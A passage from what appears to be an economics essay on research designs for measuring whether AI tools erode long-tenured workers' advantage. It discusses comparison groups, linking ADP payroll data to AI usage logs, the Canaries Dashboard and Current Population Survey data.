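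At the start, account managers with more than five years' tenure might sell 20 per cent more than equally experienced recruits. If their lead falls to 12 per cent in teams with the tool and 19 per cent in teams without it, the tool has removed 7 points of the lead. Later raises and bonuses would show whether long-serving staff also lose pay. The tool could instead widen their lead, for instance if only someone who knows the customer can tell which old emails still matter.

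The comparison group should include only teams that don't yet have the tool. Results for teams that already have it may keep changing for months as people learn to use it. Treating those teams as a stable baseline for later ones can shrink the estimated effect or even reverse its sign.

Workers' reactions are a more serious threat. Account managers who are reluctant to let AI use their knowledge, as some participants in Song and colleagues' experiment were, may start phoning instead of emailing once they know that AI will read their emails. Some may do so before their team gets the tool, which would distort the comparison group as well.

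### Linking payroll records to AI use

Payroll records cover far more people than any single firm's records could. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that the payroll company ADP covers one in six American workers. Its records also contain a rough measure of tenure that the published results by age don't use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker first appears at a firm, and their longer sample begins in January 2018, so researchers could calculate tenure for anyone who has joined one of those firms since then. If the data also let them follow workers between ADP's clients, they could see how pay changes with the move. Years in the occupation would be harder to measure, because about 30 per cent of the sample lacks a job title.

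ADP's payroll records don't show who uses AI, and because the firms in the data are anonymous, Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't add outside information on which ones had adopted it. They also cite a 2026 paper by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens on firms' AI spending and their workforces, but spending doesn't show which workers use AI or for what. A trusted intermediary could link the payroll records to AI logs by replacing names with the same codes in both, so that neither ADP nor the AI company would see the other's data.

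Researchers could also use usage logs to measure tacit business knowledge. When an AI agent lacks a fact about the firm, it can ask an employee, and the log records who answers. If an account manager answers 40 such requests a month and the number is unchanged a year later, the firm still depends on her. If it has fallen to five, the AI has probably stored most of what it needed from her. Researchers could check whether her pay rises and falls with the number of requests she answers. They would have to allow for employees who answer more requests only because they reply faster.

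Citing Chandar and Klein Teeselink, Brynjolfsson and colleagues list four difficulties in comparing adopters with other firms: firms choose whether to adopt, measures of adoption are poor, firms may act before they adopt, and adopters affect other firms. Better records, such as logs, would mainly improve the measures of adoption. If a supplier stops recruiting juniors a year before it installs its AI system, a comparison of hiring just before and just after will wrongly show no effect. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying upgrades whose dates the AI company sets, especially ones that firms didn't expect.

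### Data programmes and research agendas

AI companies and universities have begun to publish useful data. Appel and colleagues called the uneven effects of AI on workers "an important area for future research" and released data on business use of Claude by task, so that others could test their ideas. In January 2026, Anthropic added five kinds of information, including how complex tasks are, how much autonomy people give Claude and how often it succeeds. These data describe tasks, not workers, so they can't show whether anyone's pay rose. Privacy rules also limit the detail. In the 2025 geographic data, Appel and colleagues left out combinations of place and task with very few conversations or users, and a task that depends on one employee's knowledge would often be that rare.

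The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP Research publish the Canaries Dashboard, which tracks monthly employment in a fixed sample of about 25,000 firms. According to Richardson, of ADP Research, it breaks the data down by occupation, age and gender. The lab plans to try other measures of exposure to AI, including one from OpenAI. It acknowledges that its current measures ignore how demand responds when AI makes work cheaper. That response helps determine whether making account managers more productive raises their pay or reduces their number. The lab's announced plans for the dashboard do not include data on tenure.

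Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their ideal data would frequently record everyone's employment, age and occupation. Such data would show how far the ADP results apply to the whole country, but would reveal little about tacit business knowledge unless they also included tenure and AI use. Levy Yeyati and colleagues call for evidence that follows cohorts or individuals over time to answer longer-run questions about mentoring and how knowledge passes between generations.

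The US Current Population Survey already collects a little of the data needed. It asks the same households about pay twice, a year apart, and every two years a supplement asks people how long they have worked for their employer. But it follows addresses, so it loses people who move, and many of them move for a new job.

Adding tenure to the Canaries Dashboard would be cheaper than any of the four designs, because ADP already has much of the information. The dashboard could then compare 45-year-olds who have just joined a firm with 29-year-olds who have six years' tenure in the same exposed occupation. If the newly hired 45-year-olds do as badly as beginners and the 29-year-olds do as well as older colleagues with equal tenure, time in the firm is probably what protects workers. If 45-year-olds do well regardless of tenure, general experience is the better explanation.
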